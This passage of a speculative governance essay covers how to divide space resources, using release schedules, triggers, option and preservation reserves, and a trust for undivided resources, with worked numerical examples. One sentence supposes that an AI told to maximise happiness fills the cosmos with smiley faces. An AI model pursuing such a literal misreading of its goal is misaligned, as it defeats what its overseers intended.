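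The formula for V(*c*) can include this risk. Suppose the agreement survives, but there is a 25% chance that a faction has captured the process and the right view gets only 0.1 of each held unit. A held unit is then worth 0.7 on average if the agreement survives, down from 0.9. Holding is better than committing only if the chance of survival is above 67%, up from 50%. If the chance of capture is 50%, holding is never better, even if the agreement is certain to survive. Making an agreement last is therefore of little use without protecting the process that will decide how to use the held resources.

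### When learning requires use

In the cases so far, people learn simply by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases in which people learn only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies under the seabed, but biologists can study whether a wild plant has medicinal uses without anyone developing its habitat. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the usual case for caution can disappear when new information comes only from taking an irreversible step, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

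Suppose nobody can find out which view is right without using some galaxies. Holding everything would then be worth 54 per galaxy, less than the 60 from using everything now. But using 1% as a trial and holding the rest would be worth 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.7 per galaxy, and even a trial that required half of the galaxies would be worth 75. The need for a trial is therefore another good reason to use some galaxies and hold the rest. The right size for the trial depends on how much people learn from using each additional galaxy. If any use at all reveals everything, the smallest possible trial is best, but if knowledge builds up gradually, an intermediate amount may be better.

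A trial of this kind would probably need very few resources, since a single star could support a vast number of people living in different ways. It would have to be nearby, because results from another large galaxy would take millions of years to come back. It might show whether a proposed society is stable and whether its members are happy, but it could not show whether happiness is what matters, so D and E might agree on every result and still disagree about what to do with the remaining resources.

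## Writing the schedule of release

A designer who holds back part of the residual also has to write a release schedule, which sets the size of each tranche, the trigger that releases it, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, and what happens if there is no agreement. The last of these is easy to forget while everyone is on good terms. A complete clause might read: "In 2126 the custodian will release a tenth of the residual, divided however four of the five value systems agree. If they do not agree, the custodian will ask again every 20 years."

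*Carving up the future* argues for drafting such terms early, because people negotiating under time pressure borrow from whatever text exists. The first Geneva Convention, for example, grew out of concrete proposals in a book by a Swiss businessman who had happened to see the aftermath of a battle.

A schedule with several release dates needs a special justification, as does a mixture of committing and holding. One justification is that people can correct the rules after seeing how the early rounds went, which they could not do after a single division. Another is that a party still expecting a tranche has something to lose by cheating, although this incentive shrinks with the residual and disappears after the last round.

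### Percentages, shells and instalments

The space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project files under "Speculative Analysis", contains one such schedule. According to the LessWrong reply to the scenario's ending, the supplement tentatively suggests releasing a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after 100 years, another after 1,000 years, and so on. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left the space material out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington.

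Suppose the agreement has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year. The first tranche is certain to arrive, the second has a 90% chance of arriving and the third has a 37% chance, so on average they deliver 10, 9 and 3.7 percentage points of the total. If "and so on" means that each date is ten times as far away as the one before, the fourth tranche falls after 10,000 years and delivers less than a thousandth of a point on average, and the tenth falls after ten billion years. On average, about 77 points would go to whoever won the scramble for the remaining resources after a collapse.

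Shorter gaps do much better by this measure.

| Schedule | Last release | Average delivered at 0.1% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% now, then at 100 years, 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on | Year 10 billion | 23% | 14% |
| 10% every century | Year 900 | 66% | 16% |
| 10% every 20 years | Year 180 | 92% | 48% |
| 2% every year | Year 49 | 98% | 79% |

Even an annual hazard of 1% may be optimistic for an ordinary treaty. Alexander notes that the START and New START agreements on nuclear weapons together lasted a few decades, until New START expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An agreement with an even chance of lasting 30 years has an annual hazard of about 2.3%. At that rate, a 10% tranche due in a century would deliver one percentage point on average.

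The long schedule makes more sense if most of the danger comes early. In *AI 2040*, humans eventually give the final say over things like nuclear weapons to AI systems they have shown to be safe, so that nobody can break the peace. If the hazard were 0.1% a year for a century and then zero, the ten tranches would deliver 91 points. About 9 of those would still recede out of reach before their scheduled release, nearly all of them from the last two tranches. People have no reason to wait that long unless they expect to keep learning useful things for billions of years.

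The LessWrong reply proposes dividing space by distance instead, one of two ideas its author came up with in a few minutes. Everything within 1,000 light years would be allocated now, and a future competition or civic process would assign each later shell, also 1,000 light years thick. The first shell holds a thousandth of the volume within 10,000 light years and perhaps 15 million of the 10²¹ stars within reach, about one for every 500 people alive today. A mistake in that round would affect only a tiny fraction of the reachable resources, yet one person's equal share, a five-hundredth of a star's output, would be tens of billions of times the power that humanity now controls.

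Shells of equal thickness make poor tranches further out. Andromeda is in shell 2,500, after more than 2,000 shells that contain nothing larger than dwarf galaxies, and the full schedule would take over 16 million rounds. If the custodian opened one shell every thousand years and settlers left Earth only when their shell opened, about four-fifths of the galaxies would recede out of reach before their turn. Settlers could reach more galaxies by leaving for the farthest first, since the nearest stay reachable longest.

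Doubling the radius at each round would cut the number of rounds to 25, but the last round would contain about seven-eighths of the total. A designer who wants a small first step could keep the first shell and divide the rest into tranches by number of galaxies, with both near and distant galaxies in each.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann made an older proposal, with a different purpose, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (about 2017). They expect that once AI surpasses people at everything, human skills will have little or no economic value, while owners of capital will grow extraordinarily rich. They suggest that the least disruptive response may be a one-time, gradual distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. This would give people capital without taking any from its present owners.

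Paying out the rights gradually would limit the damage from bad sales. If each person received 2% of their claim every year for 50 years and sold the first five instalments for almost nothing, they would still have 90% to come. By then they would have seen what the buyers did with the first 10%. This protection works only if nobody can sell an instalment before receiving it.

### What should trigger a release

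Calendar dates are hard to dispute, and a custodian can apply them far from Earth. If people on Earth vote to release Andromeda, their message takes 2.5 million years to get there, but a custodian system that travelled with the probes can simply check a clock. The terms would have to specify which clock applies, because a probe travelling to Andromeda at 99% of the speed of light would record about 360,000 years on the way, while 2.5 million years passed on Earth.

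But a fixed date arrives whether or not anyone has learned anything. For laws that expire, Forethought suggests counting "subjective" time instead, so that a law ends after a certain amount of computation. Releases could be scheduled the same way. This would suit a civilisation that thinks faster every year, though the wait could be surprisingly short. If total computation to date doubled every year, a tranche due when the total reached a thousand times today's would be released in ten years, and one due at a million times in 20.

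Whoever owned the most computers could also bring the release date forward by running any program on them. To prevent this, the schedule could count only time spent thinking about the moral questions at issue, and require a minimum amount from the holders of each value system. Any one group could then delay the release by thinking slowly, so the schedule would also need a latest date.

Milestones tie a release more directly to what people need to know. *AI 2040* uses them for AI itself, with the United States and China raising a ceiling on AI capabilities in equal steps, then pausing at the level of top human experts while AI systems work on safety. Alexander says the scenario starts the next stage in 2040 only to keep the story moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if it takes that long to be sure. A custodian of galaxies could similarly release the second tranche once the settlements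 in the first had stayed peaceful for a century.

Physical milestones are the hardest to fake. Under Forethought's proposal to put an AI enforcer on every interstellar probe, the enforcers could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every accessible star system and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. Nobody could make that point come sooner, but it is more than 100 billion years away.

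Forethought proposes adding an if-then clause, which sets rules for something that may never happen, to new space laws now. The clause would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system unless the purpose is verifiably scientific. Forethought expects little resistance, presumably because no one is about to travel that far. The clause would gain time with little sacrifice, but it would also let any country whose consent was necessary block settlement forever.

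A more unusual if-then clause could release the residual early if the agreement were about to collapse. In the last section's example, a held unit was worth 0.74 when the agreement had an 80% chance of survival, because a collapse left the right view with only 0.1. Suppose half of all collapses come with enough warning to split everything evenly first. The right view then gets 0.5 in those cases, which raises the value of a held unit to 0.78. But supporters of a value system who expected to lose the final decision would prefer an even split, and might stage a crisis to get one.

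Votes are the most flexible trigger because voters can respond to events that no drafter foresaw. They are also the slowest to reach distant places and the easiest to block. The early tranches would probably work best with an earliest release date, a milestone or vote that allows release after it, and a final date on which a default applies. For distant galaxies, the parties would have to settle the terms before the probes left or trust the onboard systems to make the decisions.

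### Agreements that expire

The schedule may itself be a mistake. MacAskill therefore recommends, in the same Forethought essay, that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them after a set period, such as 20 years. The case seems strongest to him for decisions that nobody yet has the wisdom to make well, such as how to use space resources. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* makes a similar point about the scenario's plan to publish all AI research, arguing that people who are very unsure which policy is right should prefer one they can amend, and that research can't be unpublished.

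MacAskill quotes a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson took the figure from mortality tables, which implied that half the adults alive on a given day would be dead by then. The same reasoning gives a much longer period if people live longer. At the 0.07% annual death rate that Bostrom assumes for a world with superintelligent medicine, half the founders would still be alive after 990 years. If people could copy themselves, however, newcomers might outnumber the founders within a few years.

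Madison replied that regular expiry would risk a period with no government at all, and that as the date approached there would be violent struggles between those who wanted to keep the existing distribution of property and those who wanted a new one. For galaxies, both dangers depend on what happens when the terms lapse. If a moratorium expires and nothing replaces it, everyone is free to seize the resources, whereas an expired grant returns them to the custodian, who can still give them to anyone. A cautious designer would therefore let grants lapse but keep the ban on seizure in force until a new agreement replaces it.

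Intelsat shows how this can work. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that the United States wanted a global satellite network partly to win over other countries during its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and the definitive ones came into force four years after negotiations on them began. The interim terms applied until then, so the satellites kept working, whereas New START expired without replacement terms in force.

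The definitive agreements also reduced the power of Comsat, the American member and early leader. Comsat began with about 61% of the votes, but the agreements capped any member at 40%. A dominant party can therefore accept a smaller role at a later stage. But Comsat needed foreign partners to connect its calls, while a country that could settle galaxies alone would not need partners.

### When early winners dominate

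The LessWrong reply concedes that people could use what they win in one round to enhance themselves for the next, and calls for some adjustment to keep later rounds fair. Without one, a small early lead could grow very large. Suppose D and E compete for ten equal tranches. D gets 60% of the first, and in each later round the ratio of their winnings is the square of the ratio of their holdings. D then takes 69% of the second tranche and 96% of the tenth, and ends up with 84% of the total. Its lead grows from two percentage points of the total after the first round to 69 after the last.

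Shrinking the first tranche does not help in this model, because only the ratio matters. People's property on Earth would hardly affect the ratio either, since it is tiny compared with even the first shell of stars. The LessWrong shells would therefore limit the harm from a bad first decision but not the advantage of winning it.

A first round held today would also start from a very unequal position. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could soon give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space. Early arrivals would have the best orbits, more chances to improve their designs, and building material already in space. Current policy encourages them. Salter's *How do we settle the final frontier?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the White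 House proclaimed the solar system open to use and permanent settlement by American citizens.

The online essay *Dos Capital* describes a scenario in which the shares of the best early investors keep growing until they own nearly everything. The scenario assumes, among other things, that returns on capital stay high, machines replace all labour, property claims last forever at any scale, and nobody redistributes much. A release schedule can make the last assumption false without taking anything from anyone, because most of the resources do not yet have an owner.

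The simplest repair is to set each party's share of later tranches without regard to its current wealth. If D wins 60% of the first tranche and half of each later one, it finishes with 51% of the total. A stricter rule would deduct early gains from later shares. D would then get just under 49% of the remaining nine tranches, and both sides would finish with exactly half. Either rule needs a custodian that the early winner can't overpower, so the first tranche should not include the means to overpower it.

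### Races before each date

If a party's share depends on its strength on the release date, every party has a reason to build up strength beforehand. In Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of contests, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal competitors for a tranche worth 10 points would each spend the equivalent of 2.5 points, together wasting half the prize. Five equal competitors would waste 80% of it.

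Splitting the residual into ten tranches replaces one large race with ten small ones, and in this model the total waste stays the same. The waste grows if early winners dominate, because the parties will fight over the first tranche as if most of the residual depended on it. Fixing later shares in advance would therefore also make the first race less intense.

The parties could also compete for only a small part of each tranche. If a fixed formula divided 9 of the 10 points, two parties competing for the last point would waste half a point. Any part that depends on population or votes could use an average over the previous century, so a party that doubled its numbers in the final year would raise its average by only 1%. A random release date would remove the final rush, but the parties might then stay ready to race all the time.

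Ownership should not depend on who arrives first. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that once self-replicating industry exists, a one-year delay would be decisive, so no faction that has the technology would choose to wait. If the schedule assigns each galaxy to a named owner before any probes leave, a faction gains nothing by arriving first. Forethought also proposes that enforcers stop any probe that breaks the rules against racing.

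Between rounds, the parties might still stockpile the equipment needed to seize resources. Another commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* raises this problem about one of the alternative plans, which freezes AI capabilities but lets chip factories keep growing. If the freeze ended, AI would advance much faster than it would have before. The commenter would reduce chip production instead, to give the world as long as possible to negotiate a new deal if someone left the agreement. The equivalent in space is a limit on launchers and solar collectors. A minute of the Sun's output could send probes to every reachable galaxy, so a moratorium on probes alone would leave very little time to respond.

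### False milestones

People have a reason to fake any milestone that releases resources and to hide any that restricts their use. Forethought suggests limiting the use of space resources once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, but a company could delay those limits by recording the profits of its orbital factories on Earth. Launches are much easier to count, and 80,000 Hours envisages a rise from hundreds a year to hundreds a day, but an industry that built its equipment from asteroids would need hardly any launches.

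Moral milestones are worse. According to the LessWrong reply, *AI 2040* includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The reply objects that people would learn to satisfy whatever test the judges used, and that most would rather accumulate wealth than be good and hope for a prize. A test of behaviour from before the reward was announced would be harder to game, but it couldn't encourage anyone to behave better.

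A designer can also require several different signs of progress. Suppose there are three milestones, each with an 80% chance of registering if progress is real and a 20% chance of being faked if it is not, independently of the others.

| Milestones required | Chance of release when progress is real | Chance of release when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99% | 49% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 10% |
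| All three | 51% | 1% |

Requiring two out of three milestones is a reasonable compromise here. The result depends on the milestones being independent, which they would not be if one AI company supplied the instruments for all of them.

### When nobody agrees

Requiring every milestone or every vote makes a premature release unlikely, but it could also prevent the residual from ever being released. If each of the five value systems has a 20% chance of rejecting a fair proposal, the proposal gets all five votes 33% of the time and at least four votes 74% of the time. Some parties, such as people who want all galaxies left wild, will reject every proposal. If one of the five always objects, a proposal never gets all five votes and gets four only 41% of the time.

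One repair is to lower the threshold over time. Release might require 90% of votes at first, then ten points less every 20 years until the threshold reached 50%. A group with 15% of the votes could then block release for 20 years, and a group with 45% could block it for 80. The early votes would still encourage people to look for broad agreement, and no minority could block release forever. But if the agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 55% chance of collapsing during an 80-year delay, so a less secure agreement needs a faster timetable.

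The default on the final date also affects the bargaining before it. Suppose the evidence has come to favour D, and a fair division of a 10-point tranche would give D 7 points and E 3. If failure to agree leads to an even split, E will refuse and collect 5. If it leads to another century of waiting with a 10% risk of collapse, both sides can expect to lose about a tenth of their shares, so both should accept the fair division now. But this works only if the parties dislike delay. Even then, if the risk of collapse is 0.1% a year and the final date is less than about 500 years away, E would do better to hold out for the even split on that date.

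The default should therefore follow the evidence instead of treating every claim as equal. If D and E are deadlocked on the final date, the decision could pass to A, B and C. They already have everything they want, so they have no stake in the result and would be hard to bribe. Real people are rarely that satisfied, and an arbiter who even slightly preferred more galaxies might sell their vote. Banning payments to the three arbiters would help, as would a secret ballot, since D could not check how an arbiter it had bribed voted.

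## Choosing regions to leave untouched

A release schedule eventually allocates everything it covers, so its designer has to decide whether to leave some regions off it. There are two good reasons to do so, each leading to a different kind of reserve. A preservation reserve protects a region that is valuable as it is, such as a planet with its own life. An option reserve keeps an ordinary region unused so that later people can decide what to do with it.

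The International Seabed Authority (2024), which regulates seabed mining outside national waters, already sets aside two kinds of region in the Pacific. It holds a bank of promising mining sites for developing countries to claim later, and it closes other areas to all mining to protect the life there.

What a preservation reserve protects determines its location and size. An equal area of plain could not replace the Valles Marineris, a gigantic canyon on Mars, but protecting the canyon would not require protecting the rest of the planet. An option reserve should contain whatever later people are likely to want, so it should resemble the regions in use. Its size should depend on how likely the earlier decisions are to be wrong.

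Preservation reserves and option reserves also need different exit rules. A single mine could ruin a preservation reserve permanently, so its terms should make it very hard to open, whereas an option reserve is useless if it never opens. Suppose a designer holds back 10% of all resources from a schedule that has a 70% chance of favouring the right view. If the schedule favours the wrong view, people have an even chance of noticing before they open the reserve, and they never overturn a correct decision. A reserve that is certain to open then gives the right view an extra 1.5 percentage points on average, because the right view gets 10 more points in 15% of cases. If the reserve stays shut forever, the right view instead loses 7 points on average, because it misses the 10 points it would have received in the 70% of cases where the schedule favours it. The right view would therefore do better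 with no reserve if the chance of permanent closure is above about 18%.

### The one-eighth principle

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2018), the astronomer Martin Elvis and the ethicist Tony Milligan argue that while economic growth remains exponential, people should regard as theirs "no more than one-eighth of the exploitable materials of the Solar System". The eighth belongs to humanity as a whole, not to any one generation or group of generations, and the rest should remain wilderness. Exploitable materials include planets, moons, rings, comets and asteroids, but not the Sun and perhaps not Jupiter, whose gravity may make its matter too hard to remove. The limit applies to the total, so people could use more than an eighth of one asteroid and none of another.

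An eighth of the iron in the main asteroid belt would still be more than a million times Earth's known reserves. Elvis and Milligan put the belt's mass at about 3 × 10¹⁸ tonnes and assume that 30% of it is iron, as in the Earth as a whole. That gives roughly 10¹⁸ tonnes of iron, compared with 82 billion tonnes in Earth's reserves. If people also spared the four largest asteroids, which hold 60% of the metal, an eighth of the rest would be around 600,000 times Earth's reserves.

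Exponential growth could use up these resources surprisingly quickly. The world produced about half a million tonnes of pig iron in 1800 and half a billion tonnes of steel in 1994, a thousandfold increase. That is ten doublings in roughly 200 years, or about 3.5% a year. At the same rate, a space economy would be using an eighth of the resources after about 400 years and all of them only 60 years later, after three more doublings.

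The 400 years are about 20 doublings of an industry that starts as large as today's iron industry on Earth. If the industry started a thousand times smaller, the warning would come 200 years later, but still only 60 years would follow it. The growth rate affects both periods.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Time to reach one eighth | Time from then to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 700 years | 105 years |
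| 3.5% | 20 years | 400 years | 60 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | about 145 years | 22 years |
| 100%, as in the earlier race for sunlight | 1 year | 20 years | 3 years |

Moving outwards would add little time. The Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but at 3.5% growth that material would last only about 60 more years. The Oort cloud, a vast and distant shell of comets, would add another 80 years.

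One-eighth works as a warning line because people are bad at judging exponential growth, and the remaining seven-eighths still looks like plenty. Elvis and Milligan think people need at least two doubling times to stop before everything is used, and they chose three. A warning five doublings ahead would be less reliable because small errors in the growth rate build up, and people might dismiss it as a false alarm. They want agreement on the limit long before anyone reaches it, and before any mining company has profits to defend.

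However, the one-eighth line gives people time to slow down only if they can use some of the wilderness while they do so. At 3.5% growth, annual use on the day people reached the line would be about 0.4% of the total. Even if use stopped growing that day, it would consume the other seven-eighths in about 200 years, so people would also have to recycle nearly everything. If they could never touch the seven-eighths, the growing economy would run out of resources 60 years sooner than if it could use everything.

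The wilderness is closer to an option reserve than its name suggests, because Elvis and Milligan would consider dropping the limit if growth stopped being exponential or people found a reliable way to halt it. They also define wilderness loosely, ruling out its use as a resource but allowing visits and scientific study.

Some specialists object to setting a number so early. In Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, the NASA engineer Mark Lupisella praises the general attitude but thinks a numerical policy may go too far too quickly. The article also mentions an 1894 forecast that horse manure would bury London's streets nine feet deep, which cars soon made irrelevant. Milligan says he is inviting a conversation, and would be surprised if people a century or two from now still lived by today's reasons. Lupisella's objection seems stronger against a permanent fraction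 than against a warning line. At 3.5% growth, moving the line to a quarter or a sixteenth would shift the warning by only 20 years.

### Planetary parks and a preserved Earth

Planetary parks protect particular places. In 2004, Cockell and Horneck suggested locations for the first seven in *A Planetary Park system for Mars*. They noted that people and robots will probably want to visit the sites most worth preserving. Visitors would have to keep to set routes and landing areas, leave no waste or spacecraft parts behind, and sterilise the outside of their suits and vehicles. No uncrewed spacecraft could land in a park. Elvis and Milligan find this rule puzzling, since a crewed landing would surely pollute more.

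*Planetary parks* (Cockell and Horneck, 2006) argues for protecting representative regions, partly for their usefulness and partly for their intrinsic value, and leaving companies free to develop the land outside. *Planetary parks twenty years on. Balancing space protection with development* (2024) adds that science, beauty and historical artefacts can each count for more in some parks than in others. This flexibility should help a designer, because people with rival values could support the same park for different reasons.

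In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan rejects the idea of wilderness behind such parks. He points out that planets contaminate each other without human help. Meteorites have carried Martian rock to Earth, and samples from the asteroid Bennu contain 14 of the 20 amino acids used by life on Earth. On this view, the solar system is a construction site, and people are one of the processes at work in it. Even a nature reserve on Earth is something people build and maintain through laws and enforcement. Likavčan would still protect many places, but would weigh the risks and benefits in each case instead of imposing absolute bans.

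This criticism weakens the case for protecting a place merely because nobody has touched it, but natural damage does not excuse deliberate damage. Likavčan does not discuss the one-eighth principle, and the criticism hardly affects it, because iron left for later is just as useful if a meteorite has hit it.

Baum and Owe (2022) propose a much larger division in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, a preprint from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They would preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and convert the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. The preserved region could include the whole Milky Way and still leave almost all of the accessible cosmos for conversion. Preserving it would also hedge against mistakes in the conversion. If people told an AI system to maximise happiness and it filled the rest of the cosmos with smiley faces, life on Earth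 would still have value.

Some people would object that the proposal preserves too much. Someone who would rather have a forest than a desert may see no reason to spare Earth if something better could replace it. Others would object that it preserves too little, because they value natural processes, even lifeless ones, and may want to spare the whole cosmos. Baum and Owe have some sympathy for the first view but doubt the second. They argue that hardly anyone would want to turn Earth into another dead planet, so turning dead planets into something like Earth seems clearly good. This argument is convincing if life is what makes a planet valuable, but it gives someone who admires Saturn's rings little reason to let anyone dismantle them.

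In one variant, settlers scatter "exopreserves" through the cosmos to protect alien life and other things of special value. In another, settlers who discover a better use for resources apply it only further out, leaving the regions they have already converted as they are. The outer regions would then remain available for better uses during the expansion, for as long as anyone could still reach them.

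### Reserves among the galaxies

A galaxy left alone still changes, because its stars keep burning their fuel. People who value natural processes need not object, since burning stars are among the processes they want to protect. In an option reserve, the loss is small if later users can extract energy from the stars' matter as well as from their light. Saving all the fuel would require taking the stars apart, which a preservation reserve forbids.

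Distance is a bigger problem for an option reserve. Every galaxy outside the Local Group has a last date on which someone could leave Earth and still reach it. By a rough calculation using the standard cosmological model, that date is half a billion years away for a galaxy now 16 billion light years from Earth, about 8 billion years away for one at 10 billion light years, and nearly 50 billion years away for one at 1 billion light years. If nobody has left by then, the reserve becomes permanent, whatever people on Earth later decide. Preservationists may welcome this, because people on Earth can then no longer reach the reserve and keeping them out takes no resources.

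But the last date applies only to travellers from Earth. Settlers living 10 million light years from the reserve could still reach it more than 100 billion years from now. Once Earth can no longer reach the reserve, its neighbours decide what happens to it. A preservation reserve therefore needs either a very wide empty margin or neighbours bound by the same terms.

Keeping others out of a region may also require sending something there, such as one of the enforcers that Forethought would put on interstellar probes. This would break rules as strict as those of the Martian parks, though a machine orbiting one star in 100 billion seems a minor intrusion. In an option reserve, the machine would be an advantage, because if it arrived in time, it could carry everything needed to settle the galaxy later, and the reserve would not lapse. It would still have to receive its instructions while signals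 from Earth could reach it, or else make the decision itself.

The one-eighth limit makes much less sense for galaxies than for asteroids. If nobody could use more than an eighth of all galaxies, only 9.5% of them would remain after the floors for the satiable systems A, B and C, so the linear systems D and E would get 4.75% each instead of 48.5%. There would also be little need for a warning, because settlers leaving today at almost the speed of light would take about 12 billion years to reach the nearest eighth of the galaxies. The principle could still be useful inside each star system settlers reached, where industry could grow exponentially until it ran out of local material.

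### How to choose

Baldi, Texeira and colleagues (2017), in *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*, distinguish three ways of choosing protected land: taking a balanced sample of environments, preferring places with special qualities, and taking whatever is available. Preservation reserves should go to places with special qualities, and option reserves should be a balanced sample. A designer could proceed as follows:

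1. Protect the places that nothing could replace, such as Earth and any planet with its own life.
2. Sort everything else by type, size and the last date on which anyone could reach it.
3. Require anyone who wants to use a region to offer two of the same class and of equal estimated value.
4. Let someone else, or a coin toss, decide which of the two becomes a reserve.
5. Set a deadline for deciding whether to open the reserve, early enough for someone to get there.

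Sorting by date makes the reserves as reachable as the regions in use. If the designer expects reflection to take billions of years, the option reserve should also contain more than a proportional share of nearby galaxies.

The third and fourth steps follow a seabed rule. A developed country that wants to explore for polymetallic nodules, metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor, must propose an area large enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and supplies survey data to support the estimate. Experts at the International Seabed Authority check the values and recommend which part the applicant should get. The other part goes into the bank of sites reserved for developing countries or the Authority's own mining enterprise.

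The rule discourages cheating, because an applicant who makes one part better may lose it. But when the applicant supplies all the information, choosing at random can protect the reserve better than an expert's choice. Suppose only the applicant knows that one part is worth 70 and the other 30. If the Authority chooses at random, the applicant gets 50 on average, the same as from an honest split. If the applicant's data make the poorer part look slightly richer, and the Authority reserves that part, the applicant gets 70.

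Surveyors of the seabed took samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart in some reserved areas and up to 100 kilometres apart in others, and the International Seabed Authority admits that the data are inadequate for classifying the resources. Galaxies are easier to assess because every party can study them by telescope before anyone arrives. Telescopes also avoid what a presentation published by UNOOSA, the United Nations office for outer space, calls the environmentalist's paradox: people have to explore a place to know how to protect it, but exploring it damages it. The pairing should therefore take place before probes arrive and give their owners private information.

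### Worthless reserves

Governments tend to protect land in low demand. In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) examined protected areas in 147 countries and found that most national networks favour high, steep land far from roads and cities. Much of it would have faced little pressure even without protection.

Something similar happened on the Pacific seabed, where planners designed nine no-mining areas to represent different parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region rich in nodules. But the International Seabed Authority moved some of them from the centre to the edge to avoid existing claims. According to *Environmental Heterogeneity Throughout the Clarion-Clipperton Zone* (2021), two of the moved areas have at least 3 kilograms fewer nodules per square metre than the parts they represent, and one of those parts averages only about 7.5 kilograms. The Authority added four more areas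 later that year, and its *Environmental management plan for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone* now protects 1.97 million square kilometres, about a third of the region.

The equivalent in space would be a reserve of the most distant tenth of the reachable galaxies. Probes slower than about 96.5% of the speed of light could never reach any of it, and even light would have to leave within 600 million years to get there, so the reserve would be less generous than it sounds. Pairing each reserve with a region in use at the same distance would prevent this.

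### Exceptions

Reserves on valuable land are harder to keep. *Making parks make a difference* warns that strict protection of such land may only partly remove the incentive to exploit it, and may achieve less than looser rules would. Elvis and Milligan would allow heavy use in one part of the solar system if people use less elsewhere. They would measure use by surface area on planets and by mass among the asteroids, and might count material from Ceres, the largest asteroid, double. In *Mars Environmental Protection*, Milligan and Elvis also propose special weighting for scarce sites such as lava tubes. These adjustments are sensible, but companies could lobby over each one. For example, a company stripping helium-3 from the surface of a moon would want its use measured by mass, because a thin layer from a huge area weighs little.

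The seabed rule weakened in a similar way. Applicants for two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, found it hard to survey two equal sites, so the Authority let them offer a future stake in a joint venture instead. Every sulphide applicant chose this, as did three of the four crust contractors. Some nodule reserves did not last long either. A Belgian company contributed an area in 2013, and by 2016 a Cook Islands company had a contract to explore all of it. China has contributed reserved areas and, as a developing country, sponsored a company that received part of them.

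Small exceptions add up. If each generation opened 2% of what was left of the reserve, half of it would be gone in less than 900 years. A designer could require every exception to add to the reserve an unused region of equal value, chosen by the same coin toss. Once no unused regions remained outside the reserve, there could be no more exceptions.

### Views for which an empty galaxy is a loss

D and E consider a galaxy that nobody ever uses a complete waste, so there is a strong reason to keep preservation reserves small. This may be easy. If leaving a thousandth of all galaxies untouched, or about 10 million, satisfied the people who want some of the universe left wild, D and E would lose only 0.05 percentage points each.

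Someone who wants every galaxy left wild is harder to satisfy, because their values are also linear and they compete directly with D and E. The fairest solution is probably to let preservationists leave their own shares empty and buy more galaxies if they can. The common reserve would then need to cover only places that no party would pay to protect, such as a planet of alien microbes.

Some people who want to prevent suffering would be glad if galaxies stayed empty but horrified by a reserve full of wild animals. They could agree with preservationists about protecting lifeless regions but disagree about regions that contain life. D and E have less reason to oppose an option reserve, because they lose its resources only if it is never opened or goes to someone else.

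## Drafting the trust for what stays undivided

The residual still needs an owner until it is released. On Earth, people usually solve this problem with a trust. Trustees own the property but may use it only to benefit certain people or serve a stated purpose, and a court can intervene if they use it for anything else. The custodian of the residual would be a trustee whose powers come from a deed, the document that sets out the trust's terms.

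The deed should begin by stating what the property is for, because people will read everything else in that light. The trustees could hold the residual to divide it later, as the examples so far have assumed, or to spend it on something everyone values. Division seems the obvious choice when the only claimants are D and E and neither values what the other would do, but it is much less obvious when the claims belong to millions of individuals.

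### A million galaxy owners

A moral public good is something, such as an end to factory farming, that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they pay for it or use it. The economist Milton Friedman noticed in 1962 that everyone might be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but give less without that assurance. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the same idea to space.

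In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each of them can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something everybody values, perhaps civilisations of happy people. They value both in proportion to the resources used, but they care a thousand times as much about their own copies as about the shared good, and not at all about other people's copies. If a galaxy of the shared good is worth one point to every owner, a single owner faces these results:

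| This owner makes | The others make | Points for this owner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Copies | 1,000 |
| The shared good | Copies | 1 |
| The shared good | The shared good | 1,000,000 |
| Copies | The shared good | 1,000,999 |

If the owners act alone, each makes copies and gets 1,000 points. If they all keep an agreement to fund the shared good, each gets a thousand times as much by their own standards. But an owner who breaks the agreement while the others keep it gains another 999 points, and if everyone breaks it, each gets only 1,000 points again.

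The gain depends on how many people take part. A group of 1,000 owners would only break even, and 2,000 would double their points. In general, *n* equal owners gain from pooling if each values the shared good more than 1/*n* as much as their own favourite use.

Forethought's more detailed model has 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them, and adds a need for basics such as food. People value copies 5 billion times as much as the shared good. Without coordination, each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. With coordination, each spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good. By the model's formula, each person's satisfaction only about doubles, from 260 to 505, because the population is only twice the minimum needed for coordination to help. A dictator with the same tastes who owned everything would spend nothing on the shared good.

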